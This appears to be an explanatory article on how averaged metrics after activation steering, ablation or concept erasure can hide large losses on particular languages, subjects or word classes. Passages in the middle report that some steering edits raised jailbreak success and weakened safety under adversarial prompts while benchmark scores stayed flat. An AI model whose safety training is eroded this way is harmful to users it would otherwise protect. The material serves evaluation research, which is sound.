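# Average side-effect measures that hide damage to particular inputs after a hidden-layer edit

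## Hidden-layer edits and the usual checks on their side effects

A neural network processes an input in a sequence of layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers into a new list, called the layer's activation for that input, and passes it on. A layer's activation always has the same length, often a few thousand numbers in a language model, so researchers treat it as a vector, a point in a space of that many dimensions. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own activation at each layer.

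A hidden-layer edit is a deliberate change to these activations while the network processes an input. The weights, which are the numbers learned in training, do not change, so an engineer can switch the edit on for one request and off for the next. The target behaviour is the behaviour or concept the engineer wants to change, and any other change in the outputs is a side effect. Side effects are hard to avoid because every later layer works on the altered activation, whatever the input was about. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, mention an edit that made a model more concise but also made it seem less expert. They add that people usually check for side effects only after applying the edit, using a few hand-picked metrics. Most of those metrics are averages over a test set, and an average can stay about the same while the model gets much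 worse in one language or on one rare kind of question.

### Ways of editing an activation

The simplest edit adds a fixed vector. If $h$ is the activation of some token at the chosen layer, the edited activation is

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and the number $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. A common recipe for $v$ needs two sets of prompts, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, for instance, subtract the mean activation on prompts in one language from the mean activation on prompts in another, and use the difference to change the language in which a model writes. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, take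 the direction from a logistic regression that separates honest from dishonest responses (or compassionate from dismissive ones). They then scale $v$ to the gap between the two groups, so that $\alpha = 1$ moves an activation by exactly that gap. The scale matters to anyone comparing two papers, since a "strength of 1" has no meaning until one knows the length of $v$.

Directional ablation removes something instead. Let $d$ be a vector of length one that points along the direction to be removed. The product $d^\top h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $d$, and the edit subtracts that component:

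$$h' = h - d\,(d^\top h).$$

After ablation, $d^\top h' = 0$, so the activation has no component along $d$. For example, ablating $d = (1, 0)$ from $h = (3, 4)$ gives $(0, 4)$. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation shifts each one by the size of its own component along $d$, so a single ablation can barely change the activations for most inputs but greatly change them for a few.

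Concept erasure generalises this. It aims to remove all information about a concept, such as gender, from an activation and keep the rest. Linear methods such as INLP and LEACE project activations so that a linear classifier can no longer recover the concept. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) explain in *MANCE* that keeping the rest is difficult because networks encode correlated concepts in overlapping ways, and the person doing the erasing usually has no list of the other concepts that could be affected. The usual test is to train new classifiers on the edited activations, one to check whether the erased concept can still be recovered and others to check whether a set of control concepts survives. A concept outside the control set can disappear without affecting either result.

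A conditional edit is applied only when the input or activation meets a set condition. Herbster and colleagues compute each token's projection onto the steering direction and leave the token unedited if the projection already lies on the desired side of a threshold. Deng and colleagues add their vector only to tokens that activate features specific to the language they want to steer away from. How well a conditional edit protects other inputs depends on how well its test works. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists further variants, including rules that rescale or rotate activations.

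### Correcting a concept through a probe

All of these edits use a direction fixed before the input arrives. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) designed an edit for a person looking at one case, such as a doctor who sees a fracture or an edema in a chest X-ray and wants the classifier to take that finding into account. The classifier was not built to accept such a correction, so the method inserts it at a hidden layer. Here $z$ is the activation at that layer, $f$ is the whole network and $g$ is the part after the layer, so $f(x) = g(z)$.

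1. *Train a probe.* A probe $q$ is a small classifier that predicts concepts from the activation. Laguna and colleagues train it on a modest validation set whose images carry concept labels, and use a linear probe in their main experiments.
2. *Correct the concepts and edit the activation.* The person replaces one or more predicted concepts, which gives a corrected list $c'$. In the experiments, concepts that nobody corrects keep their predicted values. An optimiser then searches for a new activation $z'$ that minimises

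$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}^c\big(q(z'), c'\big) + d(z, z').$$

The first term penalises disagreement between the probe's prediction and the correction. The second penalises the distance $d$ from the original activation, which is Euclidean in the main experiments, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

3. *Run the rest of the network.* The edited activation goes into $g$, and $g(z')$ is the new prediction.

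In the paper's illustration, a network labels a photograph of a grizzly bear as an otter. After a user corrects several predicted attributes, the label changes to grizzly bear.

Only the distance term protects anything in the activation that the probe does not predict, and this protection can be weak. On synthetic data, the edited activations mostly stayed close to the originals at $\lambda = 0.2$, but at $\lambda = 0.4$ many fell outside the region that unedited activations occupy. Laguna and colleagues ran most of their experiments at 0.8, a value they chose as an average case and did not tune. Higher values made the corrections more effective, but they also feed the later layers activations that natural inputs may never produce.

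To score a network on how well it responds to corrections, Laguna and colleagues define its intervenability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;c'\sim\pi}\Big[\mathcal{L}^y\big(f(x), y\big) - \mathcal{L}^y\big(g(z'), y\big)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the true answer, $\mathcal{L}^y$ is the prediction loss, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of cases, and $\pi$ is the rule that supplies corrections. The bracket holds the loss before the edit minus the loss after it, so a positive value means the correction helped. Because the formula is an expectation, it can be positive even when some corrections increase the loss. For example, if corrections lower the loss by 0.2 on nine cases out of ten and raise it by 1.0 on the tenth, intervenability is $(9 \times 0.2 - 1.0)/10 = 0.08$, even though one patient in ten has a worse prediction after the doctor's correction.

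Laguna and colleagues warn that if the activations do not correlate with the concepts, or if the probe predicts the concepts poorly, the edited predictions are likely to be spurious and performance may suffer. Some of their average results do show problems. Corrections failed to help ordinary classifiers on either of two chest X-ray datasets. On a set of animal photographs, switching from Euclidean to cosine distance turned a gain into a slight fall in AUROC, a measure of how reliably a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. The paper plots test-set scores with bands for the spread across ten repetitions of each experiment, but it does not show the spread across inputs, so readers cannot tell whether a positive average hides losses on particular inputs.

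They fine-tuned the X-ray classifiers for intervenability, and corrections then began to help on average. But the training objective is still an expected loss, so it rewards a network that gains a little on many cases and loses a lot on a few. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a later set of synthetic benchmarks for concept bottleneck models (networks that make every prediction through named concepts), also measures the benefit of an intervention as the improvement in expected performance.

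### The aggregate metrics

An aggregate metric is one number that averages over a whole test set. Four of them cover most published side-effect checks. Accuracy is the share of $N$ questions on which the model's answer $\hat{y}_i$ matches the correct answer $y_i$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i].$$

Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of $T$ tokens it is the average negative log of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

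$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Cross-entropy $H$ is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Perplexity, $\text{PPL} = e^{H}$, is the same quantity on another scale. It is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same cross-entropy. If cross-entropy rises from 2.00 to 2.05 nats, perplexity rises from about 7.4 to about 7.8.

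The fourth metric compares the edited model directly with the unedited one. If $p(k \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the unedited model gives to output $k$ on input $x_i$, and $p'$ is the edited model's probability, the mean KL divergence is

$$\overline{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k} p(k \mid x_i)\,\log\frac{p(k \mid x_i)}{p'(k \mid x_i)}.$$

The average KL divergence is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities on every input. It is easy to compute on any text because it needs no correct answers, but without them it cannot distinguish an improvement from a loss. Swapping $p$ and $p'$ gives a different value, so a report should state the order. KL also detects changes that leave accuracy the same. If an edit moves a two-way choice from 90/10 to 60/40, accuracy does not change because the preferred answer is the same, but the divergence on that input is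 about 0.23 nats.

Two papers that report "cross-entropy under steering" may have measured different things. Deng and colleagues run the edited model on existing texts in languages other than the one they steer away from, and report a single loss for all of them. A rise in this loss means that the edited model has become worse at predicting ordinary text. Herbster and colleagues have the edited model generate text, then measure the probability that the *unedited* model assigns to it. This tests fluency, so a fluent wrong answer can pass. Researchers often use such fluency checks to choose $\alpha$. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that perplexity stays largely flat up to strengths of 0.4 to 0.6 and degrades markedly only from about 0.8. It also reports that accuracy on factual-knowledge tasks dropped sharply under steering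 while formal logic often held up better, a difference that a perplexity curve cannot show.

Adding more metrics does not remove the averaging. Ong and colleagues scored 67 behaviours for every edit, far more than usual, on three models. They found that steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average. But each effect is a mean over as many as 96 prompts, and differences between prompts count only as noise in a significance test.

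### A capability table from 2026

The standard check for a language model is to compare its scores on public benchmarks before and after the edit. The usual first choice is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Herbster and colleagues pair it with two tests of open-ended answers, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) pairs it with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and shows how much the result can depend on where the edit is applied. The paper's method and the baseline scored similarly on MMLU when only the last prompt token was steered. When all tokens were steered, the best baseline settings collapsed and the model produced fragments of web addresses. A check is therefore informative only if it applies the edit at the same token positions as the deployed system will.

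*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, testing six models on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Each model was tested unedited and then under six edits (three steering vectors, each at strengths of −1.5 and +1.5). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | MMLU, unedited | MMLU, range over six edits | TriviaQA, unedited | TriviaQA, range over six edits |
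|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.6 | 66.5–67.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 32.6–33.6 |
| Llama 7B | 59.6 | 51.1–56.0 | 47.0 | 43.3–46.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 46.1 | 42.9–58.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 78.2 | 75.0–78.4 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 81.1–81.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that performance "remains virtually unchanged" and that the largest change is typically below 5%. Ten of the twelve maximum changes in their table are below 5 points, and the other two are 8.5 and 12.3 points.

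The 8.5-point change was a drop in Llama 7B's MMLU score, from 59.6 to 51.1, under one of the edits. All six edits lowered that model's score, by 6.0 points on average. The 12.3-point change was a rise in Qwen 7B's score, from 46.1 to 58.4. The edit is unlikely to have taught the model new facts. The unedited 7B model scores 20 points below the 3B Qwen model, which suggests that something other than knowledge, perhaps the format of its answers, was holding its score down and that some of the edits disturbed it. Whatever the cause, the outputs changed too much to be called "virtually unchanged".

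Some of the zero changes deserve as much suspicion as the large ones. Gemma 7B scores 22.0 on MMLU in every condition. Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25, and the model has almost no accuracy left to lose. On TriviaQA, all four Qwen models keep the same score to the decimal under all six edits, although the same edits shift all four models' MMLU scores. The edits may not have affected factual recall, but a reviewer would still want evidence that they were active during the TriviaQA runs. A count of changed answers would settle this.

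Each MMLU figure also combines all 57 subjects. Llama's 8.5-point loss could be a mild loss in every subject or a severe loss in a few, and the decision whether to use the edit would depend on which it is.

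## How a small average change can contain a large local loss

Llama 7B's 8.5-point loss on MMLU could have been very uneven across subjects. If the 57 subjects carry equal weight, 42 of them could have kept their scores while the other 15 lost about 32 points each. A loss that large would take a subject from the model's average score to roughly the level of guessing.

### The weighted-sum identity

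Let $d_i$ be the change that an edit causes on test item $i$. For accuracy, $d_i$ is −1 if a right answer becomes wrong, +1 if a wrong answer becomes right, and 0 otherwise. Now divide the $N$ items into slices that do not overlap and together cover the whole set, with $n_s$ items in slice $s$. The overall change is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\left(\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i \in s} d_i\right) = \sum_s w_s\,\Delta_s,$$

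where $w_s = n_s/N$ is the slice's share of the test set and $\Delta_s$ is the average change inside it. This is plain algebra and assumes nothing about the model or the edit. It applies to accuracy, cross-entropy and mean KL divergence alike. Perplexity is the exponential of an average, so one has to apply the identity to cross-entropy first and convert afterwards.

A reviewer can use the identity to work out how much damage a reported figure could hide. If the overall score fell by $D$ and no inputs improved, a slice that lost $L$ can make up at most $D/L$ of the test set. For example, a half-point overall fall could hide a 50-point fall on 1% of the inputs. If some inputs improved, the damaged slice could be larger.

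### Dilution

Suppose a model answers 80% of a 10,000-item test correctly, and 100 of the items are in Polish. An edit cuts the number of correct Polish answers from 80 to 20 and changes nothing else. The total falls from 8,000 to 7,940, so accuracy goes from 80.0% to 79.4%. The identity gives the same change, $0.01 \times (-60) = -0.6$ points.

Few people would reject an edit over a 0.6-point fall in average accuracy. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that most of their changes were smaller than 5 points. A reviewer who tolerates a 5-point fall would accept an edit that cut the model's accuracy on a group of 625 items from 80% to zero.

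Perplexity dilutes a loss in the same way. Suppose that, on 1% of tokens, the model now gives the correct next token a twentieth of its former probability (0.03 instead of 0.6, for example), a loss of 3 nats each. Mean cross-entropy rises by 0.03 nats, so overall perplexity rises by a factor of $e^{0.03}$, or about 3%. On the affected tokens, it rises by a factor of $e^{3}$, or about 20. If perplexity starts at 7.4 on both the affected tokens and the rest, it ends at 7.6 overall and 148 on the affected tokens. On a plot of perplexity against steering strength, the overall curve would look almost flat.

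### Cancellation

If the edit also produces 60 new correct answers among the 9,900 items that are not in Polish, the overall change is zero. Accuracy on those items rises by only 0.6 points, so a gain that could go unnoticed is enough to hide the loss.

Real gains can be much larger, such as Qwen 7B's 12.3 points on MMLU. A gain of that size on 90% of a test would raise the overall score by 5 points even if the score on the remaining 10% fell by 60 points. Mean KL divergence avoids this cancellation because no input can have a negative divergence, but it is still subject to dilution.

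Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found gains and losses of nearly equal size when they steered models away from social stereotypes. They used BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups in which every question offers "unknown" as an option. "Unknown" is correct for ambiguous items, where the passage does not settle the question, and wrong for disambiguated items, where it does. Across six categories of question, steering changed 23.1% of the ambiguous answers to "unknown", along with 20.8% of the answers on 1,500 disambiguated items. Steering had made "unknown" a more likely answer whatever the passage contained. An average over equal numbers of the two kinds of item would have combined a gain of up to 23 points with a loss of up to 21, giving a net change of about one point.

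BBQ's authors keep the two kinds apart, but the score for ambiguous items can still hide a loss. Li, Song and colleagues show that it is a product:

$$s_{\text{AMB}} = r\,(2p - 1).$$

Here $r$ is the share of ambiguous items on which the model names a group instead of answering "unknown", and $p$ is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. A model that always answers "unknown" gets the ideal score of zero.

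For religion on Qwen2.5-7B, for example, they used a form of directional ablation with a strength of 8, which reverses the component along the chosen direction and makes it seven times as large. This edit cut $r$ from 0.845 to 0.485, while the published score improved slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072. Dividing each score by its $r$ gives the lean towards stereotypes among the remaining answers, which rose from 0.089 to 0.148.

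The same edit lowered the ambiguous score in all eleven categories. BBQ's other score, which covers disambiguated items and ignores "unknown" answers, fell in only eight categories and rose in two (age and religion). *Shifting Perspectives*, by Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, reports an average improvement of 12.8% on BBQ for steering vectors against eight kinds of bias. An average like this is hard to interpret without the answer rate.

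Li, Song and colleagues tested 99 configurations, and the change in answer rate accounted for more than half of the score change in only 17% of them. On Llama-3.2-3B, the disambiguated score fell in all six categories they tested while the ambiguous score stayed the same, so the edit actually changed that model's preferences.

The analysis by Li, Song and colleagues also shows that the identity holds only if the same items are counted before and after the edit. A score that ignores "unknown" answers breaks this condition, because an edited model that answers fewer questions also answers a different mix of questions. When they reweighted the question templates to match the mix that the unedited model had answered, more than half of the apparent deterioration in the disambiguated score disappeared. Counting every item and treating a refusal as a separate outcome is safer.

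Gains and losses can also fall on different groups of people. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, studied this after light fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and is not a hidden-layer edit, but an average can hide losses in the same way. They asked models to answer a survey question about religion in the role of 63 kinds of person from China, Slovakia and the United States, and compared the answers with those of real respondents. They then trained Bielik, a Polish model, on other survey answers from the five groups it had represented worst, all American. The error on those five groups fell by 16.8%. For the 58 groups they had not targeted, the aggregate statistics did not show the shifts that appeared when they split the results by country. China had been the country the model represented best, but after training its worst-represented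 groups were all elderly Chinese people.

An average can also hide failures in the target behaviour itself. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a workshop paper, compares seven types of prompt for building steering vectors and reports a positive net effect for all seven. But the effect varied greatly between samples and was often the opposite of what was intended.

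### Absence from the test set

A slice with no items in the test set has $w_s = 0$, so no loss inside it can affect the result. This often happens by chance. If a slice makes up 0.1% of use and the tester draws 1,000 items at random from real requests, the probability of drawing none from the slice is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. The probability of drawing exactly one is also about 0.37, so roughly three in four such test sets contain at most one item from the slice. The tester would need about 3,000 items for a 95% chance of including at least one. A service that handles a million requests a day would receive about a thousand from the slice daily.

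Small test sets, which are common in this field, are more likely to contain no inputs of the kind an edit damages. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that many steering papers either don't check for lost performance or measure it in ways that underestimate the loss. It recommends tiny versions of popular benchmarks together with perplexity on high-quality text. This is clearly better than no check, but a random sample of 100 questions has a 0.37 probability of missing a slice that makes up 1% of inputs. *Angular Steering* (2025), which steers by rotating activations, used a suite of such tiny benchmarks and tested its edit at every 10 degrees around a full circle. This covers the edit's settings thoroughly, but repeating the same questions at 36 angles adds no new kinds of input.

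The calculation above assumes that the tester samples from real use. Public benchmarks have a fixed subject and format, so many kinds of input have no chance of appearing in them. MMLU contains no jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that steering could make jailbreaks succeed more often while MMLU and TriviaQA scores stayed much the same for most models. They reasonably use these scores to argue that a general loss of ability did not cause the rise. But a reviewer with only those two benchmarks would have approved edits that made the models less safe.

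*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) makes a similar separation, checking whether steering preserves unrelated abilities, whether the model still refuses plainly harmful requests, and whether it stays safe under adversarial prompts. The edits largely passed the first two checks and failed the third, so someone who tested only plainly harmful requests would have concluded that safety was intact.

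One response is to list more behaviours in advance. *SteeringControl* (2025) does this by separating the primary behaviour that the edit targets from secondary behaviours that may shift as side effects. A longer list catches more side effects, but only those someone thought to include. The capability check in *Beyond Bias Scores* covered 400 MMLU questions from five subjects, so the other 52 subjects had no influence on the result. Li, Song and colleagues themselves describe the check as a limited probe.

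### When noise covers the loss

A loss can reach the average and still be too small to distinguish from chance. Almost any edit tips some close decisions, turning a few right answers wrong and a few wrong answers right. If a share $f$ of items changes in this way, with equal odds in each direction, then $d_i$ has mean zero and variance $f$, and the standard error of the overall change is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{f/N}.$$

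With $f = 0.03$, the standard error is about 0.17 points on a test of 10,000 items and 0.55 points on a test of 1,000. The 0.6-point fall from the Polish example would be more than three standard errors on the larger test and about one on the smaller. A researcher with the smaller test would report no significant change, although the edit had done the same damage.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions fell from 42.3% to 40.0% under a steering vector. The paper describes this fall as about one standard error and not significant, and reports that a control edit of matched size had a comparable effect. The loss may therefore have little to do with the chosen direction, but it would still harm users. The 95% confidence interval based on that standard error runs from a loss of about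 6.6 points to a gain of about 2, so the test cannot rule out serious harm.

The standard error of about 2.2 points may be wrong, because it treats the two runs as independent samples. If both runs used the same questions, the paired formula is the right one, and its result depends on how many answers changed. If 10% of the answers switched between right and wrong, the standard error would be 1.0 point, and the loss would be more than twice that. Recording the number of switched answers would take no extra work and would determine the standard error.

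A drop in the average that is within noise can also contain a large loss in one slice. If the 1,000 questions were spread evenly over MMLU's 57 subjects, each subject would have about 18. The model could go from a perfect score to zero in one subject, and the average would fall by less than 1.8 points, which is within one standard error (2.2 points).

Looking inside the slice often solves the problem without more data. In a 1,000-item version of the Polish example, the slice has ten items, and correct answers fall from eight to two. Random changes at a rate of 3% would affect 0.3 of those ten items on average, so chance does not credibly explain six losses. This reasoning holds when the tester chose the slice in advance, since a search through many slices is likely to turn up some that look bad by luck. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language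 Models* (2026) addresses this risk with statistical tests that limit the share of false discoveries among the differences it reports, though these tests do not make a small slice easier to detect.

### The intervention-fidelity study

In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, presented at a 2025 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Raedler, Li and colleagues steered language models against social bias. They compared pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, with fine-tuned models, which have had further training. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. The aggregate metrics hid this difference. Raedler and colleagues propose measuring "intervention fidelity", the degree to which an edit affects a model in the way its designer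 meant.

If the finding is general, it matters a great deal, because most deployed language models are fine-tuned. A team could develop an edit on a pretrained model, apply it to the fine-tuned version, see the same improvement in the aggregate score, and not notice that the improvement now had a different cause.

The abstract does not support a conclusion that strong. It names no models or datasets and gives no effect sizes, so readers cannot judge from it how often the failure occurs or how large it is. The phrase "unrelated outputs" is also ambiguous. It could mean outputs on other topics, or an answer option like the unrelated sentence in each item of StereoSet, a common test of social bias. In the second case, suppressing unrelated outputs might make the model more coherent, although Raedler and colleagues describe the effect as undesired.

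They hypothesize that fine-tuning makes the activations more anisotropic, meaning more concentrated along a few directions. Unrelated behaviours would then share directions, and an edit aimed at one would disturb the others. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) reports that behaviours with shared subspaces can affect one another under steering, which supports part of this hypothesis but does not establish that fine-tuning causes the sharing.

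The results of Li, Song and colleagues show that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions does not alone determine whether an edit has its intended effect. All five of their models had been fine-tuned this way. Steering mainly changed how often the Qwen models answered, but on Llama-3.2-3B it changed the intended preference. Each model therefore needs to be checked.

### When the mean is the right measure

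The average is still useful. If the test items are a random sample of real requests and $d_i$ measures what the operator cares about, the mean is an unbiased estimate of the expected change per request. An operator who wants to minimise the total number of wrong answers should then choose whichever of two edits has the better mean, even if it does more harm to some slice. Judging edits by their worst slice could lead the operator to reject an edit that helps thousands of people because it slightly harms a few.

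The mean is also much more stable than a slice score. At a random flip rate of 3%, the standard error is 0.17 points for the full 10,000 items but 1.7 points for a slice of 100. And the mean does detect broad damage. Herbster and colleagues found that a conditional edit that steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty lowered its MMLU score by about 16 points, while the same method lowered it by only 4 points when steering towards compassion. They traced the larger loss to the honesty edit's threshold. Neutral tokens fell on the side that triggered the edit, so the method steered ordinary inputs that needed no correction.

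The case for the mean depends on two conditions, the first being that the test has the same mix of items as real use. If slice $s$ makes up a share $u_s$ of real requests, the expected change in use is $\sum_s u_s \Delta_s$, whereas the test mean is $\sum_s w_s \Delta_s$. Polish made up 1% of the example test. For a company that receives 20% of its requests in Polish, the same edit would lower accuracy by 12 points instead of 0.6. Recalculating the mean for a different mix requires the scores for each slice.

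The second condition is that gains can compensate for losses. This is often reasonable when both fall on the same person. Someone who asks a model about many subjects and gets one extra right answer and one extra wrong answer is about as well off as before. The assumption is much less reasonable when the slice is a group of people. In the Polish example, 60 correct answers for other users don't help a Polish speaker whose assistant is now wrong four times out of five.

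The same problem arises when some errors are more serious than others. Accuracy gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong trivia answer. A tester can weight each error by the harm it causes and average the results. The argument for averaging then holds again, provided that someone can justify the number given to each kind of harm. Some operators have also promised that no language or user group will be worse off after a change. An average cannot show whether they have kept that promise, even if the test set is large and representative.

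## Predicting which inputs an edit will harm

Nobody can test every kind of input, so it helps to know where harm is most likely. The harm to an input depends mainly on how far the edit moves its activation and how sensitive the loss is to a move in that direction. An engineer can compute both from the unedited model. (Ong and colleagues forecast which behaviours an edit will change, which is a separate problem.)

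### The first-order account

Let $L$ be the loss on input $x$, treated as a function of its activation $h$ at the edited layer. The gradient $g(x)$ lists the slope of $L$ along each dimension of $h$. If the edit shifts the activation by $\delta(x)$, the loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L(x) \approx g(x)^\top\delta(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta(x)^\top H(x)\,\delta(x).$$

The gradient term multiplies the shift by the slope. The curvature term corrects for how the slope changes as the activation moves, using the matrix of second derivatives $H(x)$. For small shifts, the gradient term dominates. When an edit acts on several tokens, their gradient terms add up.

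A steering vector moves every activation by the same $\delta = \alpha v$, so to first order the inputs differ only in their gradients. Over a test set, the mean and variance of the change are

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L] \approx \alpha\,v^\top\mathbb{E}[g], \qquad \operatorname{Var}[\Delta L] \approx \alpha^2\,v^\top\operatorname{Cov}(g)\,v.$$

The mean change in loss depends on the average gradient, and the variance depends on how much the gradients differ, so the mean can be zero while individual changes are large. Suppose that $v^\top g$ is 1.9 on 5% of inputs and −0.1 on the other 95%, which makes its average zero. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss falls by 0.05 nats on the 95% but rises by 0.95 nats on the 5%, where the probability of the correct token drops to about 39% of its former value.

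Training makes a mean near zero more likely. In some networks, each layer adds a constant vector, called a bias, to every token's activation. Training adjusts the bias to lower the average loss, so after successful training, no small change to the bias should lower it further. Adding $\alpha v$ to every token's activation has the same effect as adding $\alpha v$ to the bias. On text similar to the training data, $\mathbb{E}[g]$ is therefore close to zero, and so is the first-order mean for any direction $v$.

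The average loss can then rise only through the curvature term, which grows with $\alpha^2$, while the changes on individual inputs grow with $\alpha$. Reducing the strength to a tenth would cut the average damage by a factor of about 100 but the damage to a particular input by a factor of only about 10. This would explain the flat start of the perplexity curve in *Abstract Activation Spaces*. A tester should still measure the average gradient rather than assume it is zero, because Llama models, among others, have no bias of this kind, training stops short of an exact minimum, and real requests differ from training text.

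KL divergence has no first-order term in the edit's strength, because it is zero without the edit and never negative. If an edit moves a two-way choice from 50/50 to 55/45, the divergence is only 0.005 nats, but the loss rises by 0.105 nats whenever the less likely option is correct. Moving the choice to 60/40 instead roughly doubles that increase in loss and quadruples the divergence. A tiny mean KL at low strengths is therefore weak evidence that the edit harmed no input.

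Directional ablation shifts an activation by $\delta(x) = -d\,(d^\top h)$, and the first-order change is

$$\Delta L(x) \approx -(d^\top h)(d^\top g).$$

Ablating $d$ has no effect on an input with no component along $d$, however steep its gradient. For an input with a large positive component, ablation raises the loss if $d^\top g$ is negative, because the component was helping to keep the loss low. For example, with $d^\top h = 5$ and $d^\top g = -0.3$, the loss rises by about 1.5 nats. If the component is 5 but the slope along $d$ is zero, the model was not relying on the component to get this answer, and the loss does not change to first order.

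If most inputs have a component of 0.1 and a few have a component of 8, the shift is 80 times as large for those few. With the same curvature, the curvature term is 6,400 times as large.

### Activations unlike any in training

The expansion applies to small shifts. A large shift can move an activation into a region that no natural input reaches, as happened in the synthetic experiments of Laguna and colleagues. Training did not optimize the later layers for activations in that region, and the gradient at the original activation is a poor predictor of the edit's effect there.

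One way to measure this is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average activation $\mu$,

$$D^2(h) = (h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the unedited activations. It counts a step as large if activations rarely vary in that direction. A steering vector changes it by

$$2\alpha\,v^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu) + \alpha^2\,v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v.$$

Only the part that contains $h$ differs between inputs, and it is largest for inputs whose $h$ is already far in the direction of $v$. These inputs often already show the target behaviour. For instance, a vector that makes a model more formal may push a legal letter further from the normal range than a casual message. Conditional edits are partly meant to avoid this over-steering.

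An unusual activation is not always harmful, because the direction in which it is unusual may not affect the later layers. The distance is therefore a reason to inspect an input, but it cannot estimate the loss.

### Word classes

The oldest detailed evidence comes from BERT, a language model from 2018 that fills in masked words. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested which linguistic information BERT uses for this by erasing the information from its activations and measuring how much worse the predictions became. To erase part of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on), they used INLP, which trains one linear classifier after another and removes the directions each one uses. This removed 240 of the 768 dimensions. As a control, they removed 240 random directions.

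Masked-word accuracy fell from 56.98% to 33.28% after erasure, but only to 54.55% under the control. The table gives the percentage accuracy for each class of word.

| Word class | Unedited | Random control | Part of speech erased | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 96.40 | 95.71 | 18.74 | 77.66 |
| Conjunctions | 78.01 | 72.94 | 4.28 | 73.73 |
| Determiners | 82.29 | 83.53 | 16.64 | 65.66 |
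| Pronouns | 70.29 | 61.93 | 33.23 | 37.06 |
| Verbs | 46.72 | 44.85 | 34.99 | 11.73 |
| Nouns | 42.91 | 38.94 | 34.26 | 8.65 |
| Numerals | 40.32 | 40.19 | 33.41 | 6.91 |

These results show how uneven the damage from an edit can be, but the average did not hide it, since a fall of almost 24 points is too large to miss.

This pattern makes sense because English has only a few conjunctions and determiners. Knowing that a gap needs a determiner narrows the choice to a few words, whereas knowing that it needs a noun leaves thousands, so the model has to rely on the topic, which the edit left largely intact. Elazar and colleagues found that the edited model often put content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" in place of "and". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number of predictions that a tagger labelled as nouns or verbs rose from 200 to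 3,982.

The control edit also had uneven effects, lowering the score on pronouns by 8.4 points and slightly raising it on determiners. It produced nearly half as large a loss on nouns as the tested edit did, but only about 5 of the 73.7 points lost on conjunctions. A tester should therefore compare each slice with the control's result on the same slice, since few slices had a control loss close to the 2.4-point average.

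Ranking inputs by loss gradient alone could have placed particles, the class the edit harmed most, among the safest. BERT predicted particles correctly 96% of the time before the edit, probably with high confidence in most cases, and the loss gradient is close to zero when the correct word already has a probability near one.

Because INLP removes so much, the method itself might have caused the damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with gentler methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. LEACE needed to remove only 12 directions, and overall masked-word accuracy fell by 6.5 points, from 56.98% to 50.44%, a smaller loss than under INLP. But accuracy on determiners still fell by 67.65 points, about as much as under INLP, where it was one of the worst local losses. Accuracy on verbs did not change, and accuracy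 on nouns improved slightly.

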